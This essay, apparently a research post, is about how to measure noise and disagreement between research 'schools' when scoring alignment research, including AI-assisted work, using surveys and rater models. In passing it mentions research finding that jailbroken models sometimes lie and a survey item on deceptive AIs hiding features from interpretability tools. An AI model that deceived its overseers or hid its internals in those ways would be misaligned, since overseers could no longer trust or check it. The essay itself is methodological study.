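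Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. In Ngo's view, great science introduces new concepts that nobody can compare with the old ones on a common scale. It would have been about as hard to predict which open problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve as to invent the theory. Ngo thinks bad metrics are worse than none, and wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else instead of optimising a proxy that somebody else designed.

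Marks agreed about bad metrics, but said that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to show that an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945 by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists had thought possible. Marks argued that if the proposed metric is bad, critics should explain what is wrong with that metric in particular.

Two other researchers commented with reservations. Fabien Roger thought that most of the difficulty and value lay in building good test models, and that raising an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent mattered much less than finding a tool that obviously helps a lot. Ryan Greenblatt liked the proposal but worried that the test models would differ too much from the AI systems that seem most dangerous.

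Suppose a paper presents a tool that achieves that rise from 50 to 60 per cent. A reviewer who shares Marks's outlook might call it solid progress, one who shares Roger's might call it minor, and one who shares Ngo's might call it a distraction. All three could read the paper carefully and agree on every fact, and they would probably split the same way over the next paper of this kind. The schools overlap, though. Roger and Marks agree on most of the project but would still give this paper different scores.

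John Wentworth, who is more pessimistic about mainstream alignment work, begins *The Field of AI Alignment* with a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. A reviewer who thinks most empirical alignment research is like this will give low scores even to well-designed, clearly reported experiments.

### What surveys show about clusters of opinion

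Surveys of researchers' beliefs and priorities offer only indirect evidence about how they would score research. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and described two worldviews. People who expect AI to remain a controllable tool tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that misbehaving systems can simply be switched off. Others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and give safety research a higher priority. Some of the correlations between these beliefs are only slightly above 0.25, so the worldviews are loose tendencies more than separate camps.

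Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers. Their published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the relevant questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, while machine learning academics rated it at 3.27. Although the sample of safety researchers is small, a gap this large suggests that the two groups would often disagree about the importance of an alignment paper. A study that recruits reviewers from both groups should therefore treat them as possible research schools.

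AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability, which studies models' internal workings, and about evaluations of what models can and will do, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. They also predicted this ranking accurately, so a researcher who favours theory probably knows that most colleagues don't. The averages don't show whether the same people like both interpretability and evaluations or whether each has its own supporters, but the anonymised answers that AE Studio released could.

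In 2026 CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* asked 14 researchers to rate statements from −5 to +5. They disagreed most about whether work on "s-risks", or risks of suffering on a vast scale, is more important at the margin than work on existential risks. The standard deviation was 3.2, about the same as if everyone had picked a number at random. The panel was also divided (2.6) on whether deceptive AIs will hide their features from interpretability tools, and a reviewer's view on that could easily affect how they score an interpretability paper. However, a standard deviation can't distinguish two opposed camps from an even spread of views. The panel was also unusual, with about five members who mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience, by one commenter's count.

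### Why the TASTE researchers disagreed

TASTE offers more direct evidence, because its researchers discussed their scores in pairs after judging alone. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Fable 5, summarise the disagreements, list possible causes and assign one main cause to each of the 129 disagreements. The last column of the table below sorts the causes by the test described earlier.

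| Main cause | Share | Probable type |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | noise |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | noise |
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | possible school disagreement |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | possible school disagreement |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | unclear |
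| Ambiguity about how far the proposal answers the research question | 5% | unclear |
| Other | 19% | unclear |

By this count, 23 per cent of the disagreements look like noise, 44 per cent could come from differences between schools and 33 per cent are unclear. Disagreements that arise because a reviewer doesn't know earlier work are hard to classify. A reviewer who hasn't read a paper probably still won't have read it next week, but a like-minded colleague may know it, unless the whole school ignores that literature.

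The 44 per cent is better read as an upper limit. Empirical expectations and priorities usually last, but they can be personal, so two members of one school may disagree about whether a technique will generalise. The discussions may also have made random differences look principled. A researcher who arbitrarily chose between a 2 and a 3 will still try to give a reason if a colleague asks. These figures are also shares of disagreements, which may not match shares of the variance in scores, because some causes may produce larger gaps than others.

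One case from the transcripts shows how the causes can mix. A researcher ranked first a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple, foundational step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After the discussion, she gave the two proposals equal scores but still put her first choice slightly ahead, and he kept his original ranking. This looks like a lasting difference in how much they value novelty. But she had also said that she hadn't seen relevant papers, so part of the disagreement may have come from a difference in knowledge.

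Baig and colleagues recommend that future projects have researchers judge proposals within their own narrow areas of expertise, to reduce disagreement over empirical expectations. This could prevent some mistakes. But if the specialists in an area mostly belong to one school, agreement would also rise simply because fewer researchers from other schools would be on the panel.

### Agreement about arguments despite opposite conclusions

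Reviewers from different schools may agree more if they answer a narrower question. In the LMCA test, in which several people rated the same 52 critiques, raters with opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was correct agreed closely on how strong the critique was. This is a single example, and the raters had talked beforehand. But Cooper and colleagues found more broadly that different intuitions about the underlying philosophical questions caused much less disagreement than different interpretations of the texts.

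Some differences in interpretation were about the scoring rules. One text argued that selecting an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique of this argument relied on the view that an act can be wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Raters had to decide whether to score the critique at face value, since many people find that view intuitive, or mark it down because of the well-known objections to the view. Clearer instructions could settle this without changing anyone's philosophical views.

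Three of the large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about how convincing a thought experiment was, and this one came closest to a disagreement between schools. Another was about what a text meant, and the third was about how far the original argument had already allowed for the critic's point.

A rater can judge whether a critique refutes a claim without deciding whether the claim matters, but an overall quality score for an alignment paper normally combines both judgments. If raters score soundness and importance separately, much of the disagreement between schools should appear only in the importance scores, although schools that disagree about what counts as evidence will also differ on soundness.

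### How to measure the two separately

The book *Noise* recommends starting with a noise audit, in which many people judge the same cases. Executives at an insurance company discussed by Kahneman and Nesterak expected judgements to vary by about 10 per cent, but an audit found about 55 per cent. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applied the method to human answers in two tests of AI systems and measured level and pattern noise separately.

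An audit of this kind can't show how much of the pattern noise comes from differences between schools. To measure that, some reviewers must score the same work twice, and works need reviewers from the same school as well as from different ones. The scores can then be analysed with generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The analysis splits the variance of the scores by source, then calculates their reliability for a stated purpose, such as estimating the verdict of one school or of the whole field.

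Suppose the field in the invented study consists of two schools of equal size, and quality means the average of their verdicts. The residual variance of 1 is made up of 0.4 for school disagreement, 0.3 for lasting personal preferences and 0.3 for passing accidents. Quality still has a variance of 1 and severity 0.5, so the total is still 2.5. The correlation between two scores for the same work is the variance they share divided by 2.5:

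| Who gave the two scores | Shared variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same reviewer, on two occasions | 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.2 | 0.88 |
| Two members of the same school | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Members of different schools | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.24 |

The last row has a minus sign because quality is the average of the two schools' verdicts. If one school rates a work above that average, the other must rate it the same distance below.

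A study can also work backwards from the correlations to the variances. Passing accidents account for (1 − 0.88) × 2.5, or 0.3. School disagreement accounts for half of (0.56 − 0.24) × 2.5, or 0.4. Two reviewers picked at random have an even chance of belonging to the same school, so their scores correlate at 0.40 on average. This is the same reliability as before for the invented study, and nobody could tell from it alone that the schools exist.

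Likewise, TASTE's 53 per cent agreement doesn't prove that its researchers scored almost at random. If the ten researchers had formed two schools of five, with 70 per cent agreement within each school and 39 per cent between them, the average over all pairs would also have been 53 per cent. The misreadings show that some of the disagreement was noise. Comparing agreement across individual pairs could reveal whether schools also contributed, but ten people provide little data.

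Having a reviewer score the same work twice measures their consistency over time, which *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* calls intra-rater reliability. A reviewer who remembers the first score will probably repeat it, which makes temporary influences on the score look smaller than they are, so the second rating should come weeks later if possible. Schools need to be identified before the scoring, for example from a questionnaire about research priorities. If the analyst groups reviewers by how similarly they scored, members of each group will agree with each other even when every score is random.

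The estimates also need a lot of data. With 40 works and one pair of scores of each kind per work, the difference between 0.56 and 0.24 has a standard error of roughly 0.18, so a study of that size would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

### The limit on a panel from one school

If all the reviewers in the invented study come from one school, the average of *k* reviews has this reliability as a measure of field-wide quality:

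reliability = 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 1.1/*k*)

The 1.1 consists of severity (0.5), personal preferences (0.3) and passing accidents (0.3), all of which shrink as reviewers are added. The 0.4 does not shrink, so reliability can't exceed 1/1.4, or 0.71, however large the panel is. As with a shared misreading, the panel's agreement makes its scores look more reliable than they are.

| Reviews per work | One school: reliability implied by its own agreement | One school: reliability for field-wide quality | Half from each school: reliability for field-wide quality |
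|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Two reviewers from different schools give a slightly better measure of field-wide quality than six from the same school. With six reviews per work, a one-school panel would report higher agreement (0.88) than a mixed panel but be a less reliable guide to the field's opinion.

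### When an average hides two opposite effects

The one-school panel in this example measures the difference between the arms less precisely, but it doesn't favour either arm, because school disagreement is unrelated to whether researchers used AI. In practice the two may be related. AI tools might make it easier to run many experiments but steer researchers towards established questions. A school that values measurable progress could then rate AI-assisted work a point higher than unassisted work, while one that values new concepts could rate it a point lower.

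If the panel contains equal numbers from both schools, the expected gap between the arms is zero, and the study will probably report that AI assistance made no difference, even though each school sees a difference of 1 point, twice the 0.5 assumed so far. The expected gap becomes +0.4 if 70 per cent of the reviewers belong to the first school and −0.4 if 70 per cent belong to the second. Scoring more works would make the estimate more precise, but it would still depend on who agreed to review.

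The remedy is to calculate the gap separately for each school and test whether the two gaps differ. With 20 works in each arm and one review of each work from each school, the difference between the schools is 2 points, with a standard error of about 0.62. The study would have a nearly 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference, even though a single review has a reliability of only 0.4. If the schools leaned only a quarter of a point in opposite directions, the chance would fall to about 13 per cent.

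### Different weights on the same criteria

Reviewers from different schools can agree about every strength and weakness of a paper and still give it different overall scores. Suppose two reviewers give a paper 8 for soundness and 4 for importance. If one puts 70 per cent of the weight on soundness and the other puts 70 per cent on importance, their overall scores will be 6.8 and 5.2.

*Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (Lee, 2015) describes distortions that arise when reviewers combine separate criteria into one score. One reviewer may weight the criteria idiosyncratically, or many reviewers may share a weighting that works against the aims of science. For example, funders say they want innovation, but Lee cites an analysis of 32,546 applications to the US National Institutes of Health in which one extra point for a proposal's approach changed the overall score nearly five times as much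 as one extra point for innovation.

One proposed correction is to apply the same weights to every review. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) uses all the reviews from a conference to find the rule that best predicts the overall scores from the criterion scores, on the condition that a higher criterion score never lowers the result. It then replaces each reviewer's overall score with the rule's score. In the example above, a rule with equal weights would give both reviewers a 6.

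The organisers of the AI conference AAAI used the method in 2022. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) found that some of the fairness conditions behind the method conflict with its ability to reflect what most reviewers agree on. A more basic objection to using it to compare research schools is that it removes disagreement over weights by imposing a compromise, with no reason to think that the compromise is right. It also does not address disagreement in the criterion scores themselves, such as different beliefs about whether a result is important.

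The same idea is more promising as a way to measure disagreement. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) calculates commensuration bias for each review as the distance between the reviewer's overall score and the score that the common rule gives. Conference chairs have used such figures to alert the responsible area chairs to unusual reviews. A single large distance could come from a careless mistake as easily as from unusual priorities. If one reviewer's scores repeatedly differ from the rule's in the same direction, personal priorities are the more likely explanation, and if a whole group's scores do, the group may share a research school.

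*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes an experiment in which people evaluated the quality of reviews. It compares a common rule for all evaluators with separate rules for different types of evaluator. The separate rules fitted no better (an average error of 0.465, against 0.456 for the common rule), so there was no sign that the types used different weights. An alignment study could test for differences between schools in the same way, by checking whether separate rules for each school predict held-out scores better than a common rule does.

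Psychologists use a related technique, the lens model, to separate how much weight a person gives each factor from how inconsistently they apply those weights. According to *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, lens-model research suggests that inconsistency usually limits the quality of judgements more than bias does. If that holds for alignment reviewers, some of what looks like a difference in priorities is noise.

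AI judges may have different priorities from human researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each TASTE pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83). The human researchers' preferences were almost unrelated to those ratings (0.07 to 0.23) but moderately related to the models' ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51). The models may weight importance more heavily than researchers do, or they may have a different idea of what is important. Either way, adding more such AI judges to a panel would be like adding reviewers from a single research school.

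### Whether a single quality score exists

Averaging scores across schools assumes that the scores all measure the same quantity. Lee (2012) questions this assumption in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn observed that scientists who all value accuracy can still disagree about which theory is more accurate, because they differ on which phenomena a theory must get right. Lee argues that, for the same reason, reviewers who all value novelty can disagree about whether a paper is novel. Such disagreement can be reasonable when two camps compete and the evidence is mixed. An editor who deliberately picks reviewers from both camps should then expect their scores to correlate weakly.

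In support, Lee cites ratings of grant applications to the Australian Research Council, where a single rating had a reliability of 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology. Low agreement on single criteria fits Lee's account, but pure noise would also produce it. A study of more than 400 reviews of psychology manuscripts is a little more informative. Pairs of reviewers rarely made the same critical points, but they also seldom contradicted each other, because they mostly wrote about different aspects of a paper. Lee leaves open how much of the disagreement is reasonable, and accepts that authors' results still depend too much on which reviewers they get.

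If quality is plural in this way, a study should report each criterion and each school separately, and claim an overall improvement only when the schools agree on one. Heesen (2022) supports this in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences, to argue that grant reviewers often cannot avoid commensuration bias. A better formula would therefore not always remove the problem. The drawback of reporting separately is that many comparisons will have no overall winner.

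Others hold that one school is right. Ngo leans this way in commenting that science works because researchers answer to reality and do not need their peers' consent. If the school that rates AI-assisted work a point higher is right, an average of zero is wrong by a point, and a bigger panel with the same mix of schools would be just as wrong. Reviewer scores can't show which school is right, so supporters of this view need outside evidence, such as whether a school's predictions about new AI systems come true. They too have a reason to want results published separately for each school, since readers could then discard the mistaken school's scores once the evidence is in.

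For a laboratory or funder that has to decide now whether AI tools are helping, an average may still be the fairest summary available, but it requires deciding whose opinions count and how much. Counting every researcher equally would favour approaches that are already popular, and the AE Studio survey suggests that theorists would have little influence. Equal weights for each school would protect minority views, but the result would depend on how the analyst divides researchers into schools. If one school sees a one-point gain and the other a one-point loss, the weighted average can fall anywhere from −1 to +1, so the study should fix and publish the weights before anyone sees the scores.

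## Rater models that correct for reviewers' habits

Differences in how harshly reviewers score are a more routine problem than disagreement between research schools. A statistical rater model can remove some of these differences by estimating the quality of the works and the reviewers' habits together from the same scores. With suitable terms, the model can also show whether research schools disagree about AI-assisted work.

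### Subtracting each reviewer's average

The simplest correction is to subtract each reviewer's average from that reviewer's scores. This method succeeds when all reviewers score the same works, but not when they score different ones. Suppose three reviewers each read two of four works, and their scores have no residual noise. Reviewer A scores everything 2 points too low, B is neutral and C scores everything 2 points too high.

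| | Work 1 (assisted) | Work 2 (assisted) | Work 3 (unassisted) | Work 4 (unassisted) | Assisted minus unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | +2 |
| Reviewer A's scores | 5 | 4 | – | – | |
| Reviewer B's scores | – | 6 | 5 | – | |
| Reviewer C's scores | – | – | 7 | 6 | |
| Average of raw scores | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| Average after subtracting each reviewer's mean | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
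| Additive model | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | +2 |

The raw averages are higher for the unassisted works because the harsh reviewer, A, read only assisted works and the lenient one read only unassisted works. Subtracting each reviewer's mean correctly puts the assisted works ahead but recovers only a quarter of the difference, because A's mean reflects both A's harshness and the high quality of the two works A read, and the subtraction removes both.

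The additive model in the last row uses comparisons within each reviewer's scores. Reviewer A scores work 1 one point above work 2, B scores work 2 one point above work 3, and C scores work 3 one point above work 4. Work 1 must therefore be 3 points better than work 4, however harsh or lenient the reviewers are. With more data, the model finds the qualities and severities whose sums come closest to the scores. It assumes that a harsh reviewer takes the same number of points off every work.

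The result depends heavily on B, the only reviewer who read works from both arms. If B had scored work 2 one point too high, the estimated difference would have been 3 points instead of 2.

### Shrinkage towards the average

If a model estimated each work's quality and each reviewer's severity separately and freely, the estimates would absorb much of the residual noise in real scores. A mixed model avoids this by assuming that the works' qualities come from one normal distribution and the reviewers' severities from another. Statisticians call these random effects, and they call effects estimated without such an assumption fixed effects.

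The assumption pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, which is called shrinkage. If the reviewers' severities are known and a work has *k* reviews:

estimated quality = average quality + *F* × (work's adjusted average score − average quality)

*F* = variance of quality / (variance of quality + residual variance / *k*)

In the invented study, both variances are 1. If a work scores 2 points above average in a single review, its estimate is 1 point above average. With four such reviews, the estimate is 1.6 points above average. The factor *F* is the reliability of the average review score after correcting for reviewers' severity.

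The same logic applies to reviewers. If nobody else has read the works a reviewer scored, a low average could reflect severity, weak works or noise. With the invented study's variances, the model attributes only 20 per cent of the reviewer's deviation from the overall average to severity after one review, 50 per cent after four and 83 per cent after twenty.

Shrinkage can make the difference between the two arms look too small if an analyst first estimates every work's quality and then compares the arms. A model that doesn't distinguish the arms pulls all the estimates towards the same average, so with one review per work it would cut a true difference of 0.5 points roughly in half. To avoid this, the model has to include the difference between the arms.

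### AI assistance as a coefficient

To include it, one adds a term to the equation used so far:

score = average of unassisted works + *β* × assisted + quality + severity + residual noise

"Assisted" is 1 for an AI-assisted work and 0 for an unassisted one. Quality now means how far a work is above or below the average of its own arm. The coefficient *β* is the true difference between the arms, which is 0.5 in the invented study. The model does not shrink *β* because it is a fixed effect.

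If the model could remove severity perfectly, the reliability of a single review would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. The observed standardised difference would rise from 0.32 to 0.35, and the number of works needed per arm for 80 per cent power would fall from about 157 to 125. That is a useful reduction of a fifth, but perfect scoring would need only 63. The remaining gap comes from residual noise, which correcting for severity does not reduce.

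How close a study gets to 125 depends on how it assigns and models reviewers. Suppose each work gets one review and each reviewer scores four works:

| Assignment and analysis | Works per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Works drawn at random from both arms, severity ignored | 157 |
| Works drawn at random, reviewers as fixed effects | 167 |
| Works drawn at random, reviewers as random effects | 144 |
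| Two works from each arm for every reviewer | 125 |

Fixed effects do worse here than no correction. They use only comparisons within a reviewer's scores, and one reviewer in eight will by chance get four works from the same arm and so contribute nothing. With more than five works per reviewer, fixed effects would do better than no correction. Random effects also use comparisons between reviewers, but give these less weight because differences in severity make them less precise. The balanced assignment gives the best result and doesn't require estimating severity.

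Random effects can still mislead in a very small study. For the six scores in the earlier example, a mixed model with the invented study's variances estimates the difference at −0.4 points, when the true difference is +2. Severities of 2 points in either direction are almost three standard deviations from the average, so the model attributes too much of the gap between A's and C's scores to differences between the works. The estimate's standard error is about 1.5 points, which is at least large enough to show that four works are too few for a precise estimate.

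Another reason to use random effects is that a study usually aims to describe reviewers in general, not just the few who took part. Reviewers may differ in how they react to AI-assisted work as well as in how severe they are, so the model should let *β* vary between them. If *β* has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across reviewers and the same three people score every work, the standard error of the average difference cannot fall below 0.5/√3, or about 0.29 points, even with thousands of works.

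In their 2024 comparison of AI and human research ideas, Si and colleagues fitted a model of this general form, with the source of the idea as a fixed effect and ideas and reviewers as random effects. AI ideas scored an estimated 0.756 points higher on novelty than human ideas (standard error 0.331). The variance was 0.803 for reviewers and 0.412 for ideas, so reviewers differed more in severity than the ideas differed from one another. An analysis that ignored who wrote each review would have left out the larger source of variation.

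*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used a similar coefficient to compare developers' evaluations of their own systems with outside evaluations. The coefficient for developers stayed negative in all seven categories after the model adjusted for annotators' severity. Adding a term for each item greatly improved the model. In the sensitive content category, the standard deviation was 1.50 for this term and 0.31 for annotators. The paper interprets this as item-specific disagreement, but both annotators' ratings of an item appear to share the term. If so, the term mainly captures real differences between items.

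### What happens when an analysis ignores who the raters are

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much it hurts an evaluation to treat each rating as if it came from a new person. They used large sets of ratings that identify each rater, and simulated comparisons between two AI models, one of which had 30 per cent of its responses altered at random. One version of the simulation drew a new group of raters for each item, while the others kept the same group across several items, as most real studies do.

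In one data set, 123 people rated all 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the *p*-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew raters separately for each item and 0.045 when it kept them together. In another data set, small groups rated social media comments in batches of 20. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500 on most measures.

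These were brief labels, so the multiples may not apply to research reviews. But the same thing can happen whenever a few reviewers score many works, because their habits recur throughout the data. A study can correct for this only if it records which reviewer gave each score, and Pandita and colleagues note that public data sets often leave this out.

### Calibration at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, formerly abbreviated NIPS, has used rater models for much of its history. According to the post *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014), John Platt first implemented one in 2002. He and Chris Burges later described it as regularised least squares, an additive model that shrinks estimates by penalising large ones. For the 2013 conference, Hong Ge, Max Welling and Zoubin Ghahramani replaced the penalty with normal distributions for paper quality and reviewer severity, so the variances determine how strongly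 the model shrinks each estimate.

Cortes and Lawrence independently arrived at almost the same model in 2014. They had about 6,000 scores of 1,678 papers from 1,474 reviewers. Estimating every paper's quality, every reviewer's severity and every residual separately would have involved more unknowns than scores. They modeled all three as normally distributed, which left only four numbers to estimate: the mean score and three variances.

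| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the paper | 1.28 | 46% |
| Severity of the reviewer | 0.24 | 9% |
| Residual ("subjective" opinion) | 1.27 | 46% |

The organisers calibrated each score by removing only the reviewer's estimated severity, keeping the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Area chairs saw the calibrated score next to the original. The organisers also drew 1,000 sets of scores from the model and estimated each paper's probability of acceptance by counting how often it would have scored high enough to be accepted.

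Cortes and Lawrence conclude that about half of the variance in calibrated scores (1.27 of 2.55) is subjective. They attribute it to differences in expertise or perspective, so it may include disagreement between schools of thought as well as chance differences between reviewers. Correcting perfectly for reviewers' severity would have raised the reliability of a single review only from 0.46 to 0.50.

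The actual gain was probably smaller, because most reviewers scored about four papers. With these variances, scores on four papers can identify 27 to 43 per cent of the variance in reviewers' severity, depending on how precisely other reviews measure the papers' quality.

The figure of 0.50 also looks too high. Cortes and Lawrence consider it consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees in their experiment, but that correlation is between averages of at least three reviews, and 0.50 is the reliability of a single review. If single reviews had a reliability of 0.50, averages of three would correlate at about 0.75, roughly three standard errors above the observed value. The observed correlation implies a single-review reliability of about 0.29. Their simulation also overestimated agreement, keeping about 62 per cent of accepted papers in a rerun when the real committees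 agreed on about half.

Discussion between reviewers of the same paper may have inflated the model's figure, as it may have inflated Huang's ICLR estimates. A rater model can't separate effects that the data don't distinguish, so it works best on scores that reviewers gave independently.

Some models also use reviewers' stated confidence. *Calibration with confidence* (2015) proposes a Bayesian method that does this, but when Ge, Welling and Ghahramani added confidence to their own model, its predictions of held-out scores did not improve. Confidence may depend as much on the paper as on the reviewer. In the 2014 experiment, the two committees' average confidence in the same paper correlated at 0.39, and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers.

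### Models for rating scales

The models described so far treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. They also don't account for the scale's upper and lower limits. If a lenient reviewer gives both a good paper and an excellent one the top score, subtracting that reviewer's severity cannot recover the difference between them.

An ordered probit model assumes that each reviewer forms an impression on a continuous scale, made up of the work's quality, the reviewer's severity and normally distributed noise. Cut-off points divide that scale into the available scores. A work gets a 4, for example, if the impression falls between the cut-offs for 4 and 5. The model estimates the cut-offs from the data, so the steps between scores can be unequal. Huang's model of ICLR scores is an ordered probit model without a severity term.

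The many-facet Rasch model, common in educational testing, handles several criteria at once. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it to study how language models rate hate speech. For research reviews, it would be:

log(probability of score *k* / probability of score *k* − 1) = quality of the work − difficulty of the criterion − harshness of the reviewer − threshold for score *k*

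A criterion is difficult if works seldom score highly on it. The model subtracts harshness, so a harsh reviewer has a positive value. An increase of 1 in harshness divides the odds of a work getting the higher of two neighbouring scores, rather than the lower, by about 2.7. The model assumes that quality has a single dimension and that reviewers differ only in harshness, but analysts can test these assumptions by adding terms.

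Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine language models with the people who had rated the same comments. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median person. On the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation, the models' thresholds were out of order, meaning the answer options did not work as a steady progression. The models still agreed closely on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so high agreement among AI judges does not show that they use a rating scale as its designers intended.

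They then added a term for each combination of rater and group the comment targeted. Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant, so a model's severity depended on which group the comment targeted. The equivalent in a study of AI assistance is a term for each combination of reviewer and study arm. A general correction for severity would not remove an AI judge's preference for AI-assisted work, but this term would estimate how far its preference differs from other reviewers'.

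### Reviewers who differ in scale use and precision

A harsh reviewer can still rank work well. In the study of student teams, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored proposals 0.83 points lower than the human panel on average, but its scores had the highest rank correlation with the panel's of any AI judge, at 0.46. Qwen 2.5 72B scored only 0.34 points too high, but its correlation was 0.28. Shifting every score by a constant would largely correct Claude's harshness but would not improve Qwen's ranking of the proposals.

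Richer models therefore give each reviewer a scale factor and a noise variance as well as a severity:

score = overall mean + severity of reviewer *j* + scale factor of reviewer *j* × quality + noise with variance specific to reviewer *j*

The scale factor is below 1 for someone who gives nearly every work a 5 or a 6, and above 1 for someone who uses the whole scale. The noise variance measures how imprecise a reviewer's scores are. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) shows that, for reviewers without bias, the best weights are proportional to 1/variance. If two reviewers' errors have variances of 1 and 4, their weights should be 80 and 20 per cent, and the error variance of the weighted average is 0.8. A simple average would have an error variance of 1.25, which is higher than the variance of 1 from using the more precise reviewer alone.

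These weights depend on accurate estimates of precision. With four scores from a reviewer, the estimate of the noise variance would have a standard error of about 80 per cent of the true variance, even if the works' quality were known. Precision also varies by topic. *PeerReview4All* (2018) argues against giving each reviewer a single precision, because machine learning conferences cover too many areas for anyone to be equally competent in all of them. *Calibrating reviews of conference submissions* (Guiver, 2010) reports that the chairs of the KDD data-mining conference asked for a rater model to allow for differences in reviewers' expertise, attention to detail and available time.

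### Categories in place of scores

Reviewers sometimes give verdicts such as "sound" or "flawed" instead of scores. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, designed for doctors' judgements of patients, assumes that each work has a true category that nobody observes and that each reviewer has their own error rates, such as the chance of calling a flawed work sound. The calculation starts with the majority verdict on each work. It estimates each reviewer's error rates from those verdicts, uses the error rates to revise the probable category of each work, and repeats these two steps with the revised categories until the estimates barely change.

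Suppose half of all works are sound. Reviewer A calls 90 per cent of sound works and 20 per cent of flawed works sound. For reviewers B and C, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. If A calls a work flawed while B and C call it sound, the odds that it is sound are (0.1/0.8) × (0.6/0.4)², or about 0.28 to 1, which is a probability of 22 per cent. The more accurate reviewer therefore outweighs the majority. To estimate the effect of AI assistance, an analyst can let the share of sound works differ between the arms with and without it.

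The model assumes that reviewers make errors independently, given the true category. If B and C share a misconception, the model counts it twice and may rate both reviewers as accurate because they agree.

### What the assignment has to provide

A rater model can compare two works only if a chain of shared reviewers and works connects them. In the three-reviewer example, such a chain connects work 1 to work 4, but it would break without B. A one-point change in the quality of works 1 and 2 could then offset a one-point change in A's severity, leaving every predicted score unchanged, so there would be no way to tell from the scores which values were right.

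When each arm has its own panel, a model with fixed reviewer effects cannot estimate *β*. A model with random effects can, but only by assuming that the panels are random draws from the same pool of reviewers. The estimate's standard error should be large, and adding more works will not make up for having few reviewers.

Rankings need the same kind of link. In Chen and colleagues' study, reviewers ranked the proposals for each research question separately. The AI-assisted and unassisted teams had mostly worked on different questions, so the researchers could compare their scores but not their ranks.

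A correction can do harm even with a connected assignment. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 machine learning conference ICML, who found reviewer normalisation "significantly harmful". They attribute the harm to small samples and oversimplified models. For example, one reviewer's 0.2 may mean the same as another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. A model that adjusts only for reviewers' severity cannot fit both pairs. Adding a scale factor would fit both but might fail on a third.

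Wang and Shah study what can be learned from scores when each reviewer's scale may be distorted in any way that preserves the order of the works. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two works, assigned at random. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better work 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The work assigned to the lenient reviewer always scores higher, so choosing the higher-scoring work is right only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can beat random guessing for every possible distortion.

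A rule that chooses partly at random can pick the better work more than half the time. It usually picks the higher-scoring work, and does so more often when the gap between the scores is larger. In this example the gap is 0.8 if the lenient reviewer has the better work and 0.4 otherwise, so a large gap suggests that the higher-scoring work is better. One version of the rule picks the better work 54 per cent of the time, a small gain that depends on assigning the works to reviewers at random. For a study of AI assistance, random assignment is safer than relying on a model to correct for an unbalanced assignment.

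### Minority schools

Models that weight reviewers by precision have a more serious problem when reviewers belong to different research schools. These models measure precision by how close a reviewer's scores are to the other reviewers' scores, so a careful reviewer from a minority school can look like a careless one.

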